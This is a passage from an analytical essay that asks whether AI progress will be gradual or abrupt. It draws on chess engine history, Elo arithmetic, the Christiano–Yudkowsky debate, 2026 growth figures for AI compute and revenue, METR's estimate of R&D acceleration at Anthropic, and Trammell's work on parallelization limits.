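The atomic bomb is the hardest case for this version of the rule, because weapons already attracted many people and a great deal of money. Christiano accepts that the bomb was closer to a jump than almost any other technology. He estimates that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and he notes that the project took years and tens of billions of dollars. But he puts the project's share of total munitions spending at only a couple of per cent, so a small part of a crowded field's budget bought an enormous increase in the power of a single bomb.

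Yudkowsky answers that someone could make even the bomb look like gradual progress by plotting destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry instead of destruction per bomb. How gradual chess progress looks also depends on the graph. Deep Blue was slightly behind the trend for the best machines at any price, but five to nine years ahead of what an ordinary buyer could get. Crowding probably makes jumps less common, but Go and the bomb suggest that it doesn't rule them out, especially where one project has far more money than its rivals or a method they lack.

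### Smooth ratings and abrupt results

Even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, their effects may increase abruptly. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that a system with 95% of the technology of a later one may have less than 10% of its impact. He asks which earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and now has 10% of its value. Chimpanzees, he says, have most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

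Under the Elo formula, a chess program rated 200 points below the world champion should score 24% against him, and one rated 200 points above should score 76%. A program that improves by 50 points a year takes eight years to get from one to the other. Its expected score rises gradually over that time, but the expected winner of a match changes only once. Most of the public noticed the change in 1997, after decades of steady improvement.

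How often AI will encounter such thresholds depends on the task. An assistant that writes slightly better reports each year has no obvious threshold, while a system that must work without supervision may be nearly useless until it is very reliable. The chess record can't show how common these thresholds are, because a rating measures ability at one task, not what people can do with that ability.

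If a surge in investment made progress ten times as fast, the eight years would shrink to less than ten months. People would still see weaker systems first, but they would have little time to respond. The objection from effort therefore makes smooth progress less reassuring, even though it doesn't show that progress would jump.

### How fast is the effort in AI growing?

The inputs to AI are growing far faster than those to chess ever did. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue is a rough guide to spending because the companies use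 it to pay for more computing.

| Input | Growth | Time to grow tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programmers, full-time equivalents, 1967–86 | about 10% a year | 24 years |
| Chess programmers, full-time equivalents, 1986–2005 | little or none | – |
| Computing used by chess programs in play | 38% a year | 7 years |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold a year | 1.9 years |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2024 | 3.2-fold | 2 years |
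| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7-fold | 1.5 years |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2026 so far | 8-fold, annualised | 1.1 years |

Combined revenue growth has sped up partly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, makes up a larger share of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would grow faster even if neither company did. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it accounts for most of the revenue.

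Research staff are harder to compare because companies rarely say how many of their employees do research, but we can make a rough lower estimate of the growth in effort without a head count. Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two-thirds of the research input at AI companies. If research computing has grown in line with world capacity and the number of researchers hasn't grown, total effort has grown about 2.2-fold a year, doubling every ten or eleven months. Effort in chess doubled every 3.3 years before 1986, based on the similar guess used earlier, which gave people and computing equal weight.

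AI is therefore well outside the range of what happened in chess. The chess effort grew, but never nearly this fast for long, and most of its growth came from improvements other people made to computers. Christiano and Yudkowsky would draw different conclusions from this. Christiano thinks tens of billions of dollars and a clearer plan for spending them make AI a typical industry, in which surprises get smaller. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he hadn't been imagining a plan, and that he worried about AI because he expected it to be unlike earlier technologies.

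### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

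Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from other developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

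METR tentatively estimates that AI help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that AI help alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

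An acceleration of this size would take much more effort if AI research responded to effort as Stockfish does. With Stockfish's λ of 0.392, doubling the pace requires nearly six times the effort. This is only an illustration, because an index of test scores is not the same as software efficiency, but it suggests that AI help may already be equivalent to having several times as many researchers. No chess project ever had such an increase in programming effort, and although chess engines helped train their successors' neural networks, they did not write or debug code.

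The estimate also shows how smooth progress can look like a jump from outside. Including Anthropic's unreleased models shows a general acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one step up, at the company's model Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The Swedish chess list had a similar omission, because it left out the machines in well-funded laboratories. If AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves, progress could be gradual inside a company and arrive in jumps for everyone else.

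AI's help with research could also make the acceleration compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Yudkowsky made a similar calculation for computer chips in 2013. If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, engineers who ran on those chips would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next, then 4.5, and would reach infinite speed after 36 months. He did not believe the 36-month figure, but he thought the direction was right. Both calculations assume that each improvement is as easy to find as the last. If returns to effort were like Stockfish's, which are probably below 1, the extra help would not keep up with the growing difficulty and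 progress would eventually slow.

### A sudden surge and a spread-out one

The timing of a surge affects how smooth progress looks, even when the total size of the surge is the same. The table applies Stockfish's figures to the average chess record, in which hardware and software each added 25 Elo a year. It compares effort that climbs steadily over ten years to a hundred times its actual level with effort that is a hundred times its actual level from the first day.

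| Effort, relative to actual | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 5 | Gain in year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Rising steadily to 100 times | 52 | 73 | 92 | 740 |
| 100 times from the start | 152 | 84 | 65 | 910 |

The steady surge nearly doubles the pace of progress, but so gradually that no single year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The sudden surge brings three years' worth in the first year, still well short of a ten-year jump, and then slows. At its present rate of growth, AI computing takes just under four years to rise a hundredfold, so it falls between the steady and sudden surges.

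These results depend on how well researchers can work in parallel, which λ measures. If they could divide the work perfectly, λ would be 1, and a hundredfold surge would add about 700 Elo in its first year, equal to fourteen years of ordinary progress. The calculation also leaves out chance, so it excludes jumps that come from one unusually good idea. It shows only that extra effort alone probably would not cause a jump if the work is hard to divide.

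Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think that people have difficulty turning more investment into faster progress. For example, he believes that human science gains remarkably little from adding scientists, since 1970 to 2010 did not bring more change than 1930 to 1970, even though there were vastly more scientists. He admits that he knows most of the relevant fields only from a distance.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been able to read the team's discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

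If Yudkowsky is right about human researchers, the objection from effort fails for the period it was meant to explain, because many more chess programmers would not have sped up progress by much. But he blames much of the problem on limits that AI systems might not share. People have to pass on what they know through speech and years of teaching, whereas an AI system could copy its skills directly. On this view, chess is a fairly accurate guide to how fast human researchers can make progress, but a poor guide to how fast AI researchers would.

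### How many researchers can work at once?

The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has proposed a way to include these limits in models of research. Most models, including the one fitted to Stockfish, assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

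He suggests that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the means of dividing and recombining their work. He calls these means parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. If AI takes over AI research and the number of AI researchers explodes, there are three possibilities:

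- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the usual models are right and progress can accelerate as they predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress accelerates more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

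Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, is a good example of parallelization technology because it lets many contributors try out changes at once without knowing what the others are doing. Stockfish's faster progress in its first year on Fishtest may have come as much from a better way of dividing the work as from the extra computing. If the volunteers had lent their computers without Fishtest, the engine's three main developers probably couldn't have thought of enough changes to keep the machines busy.

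Trammell believes that in the past a lack of researchers and equipment usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. This seems true of computer chess before the 1990s, when teams were small and short of computer time. That supports the critics, because it suggests that the early field could have absorbed more people before they got in each other's way.

There are limits to how much extra resources can speed up AI research. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't necessarily finish each one sooner. A million AI systems doing research would also each need something useful to do. Copies of the same system tend to have the same biases, and Trammell thinks that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred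 copies of Einstein would have.

However, copies need no training and can share their code and results immediately. Trammell expects that the change from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. This change would most closely resemble the sudden surge in the table, since a company could add researchers as quickly as it could find chips to run them. It would also raise λ, at least for a while, just when effort was growing fastest.

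Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Improving a chess engine would also be a suitable problem, because Fishtest can already detect gains of a few Elo points and researchers could compare the agents with more than a decade of human contributors.
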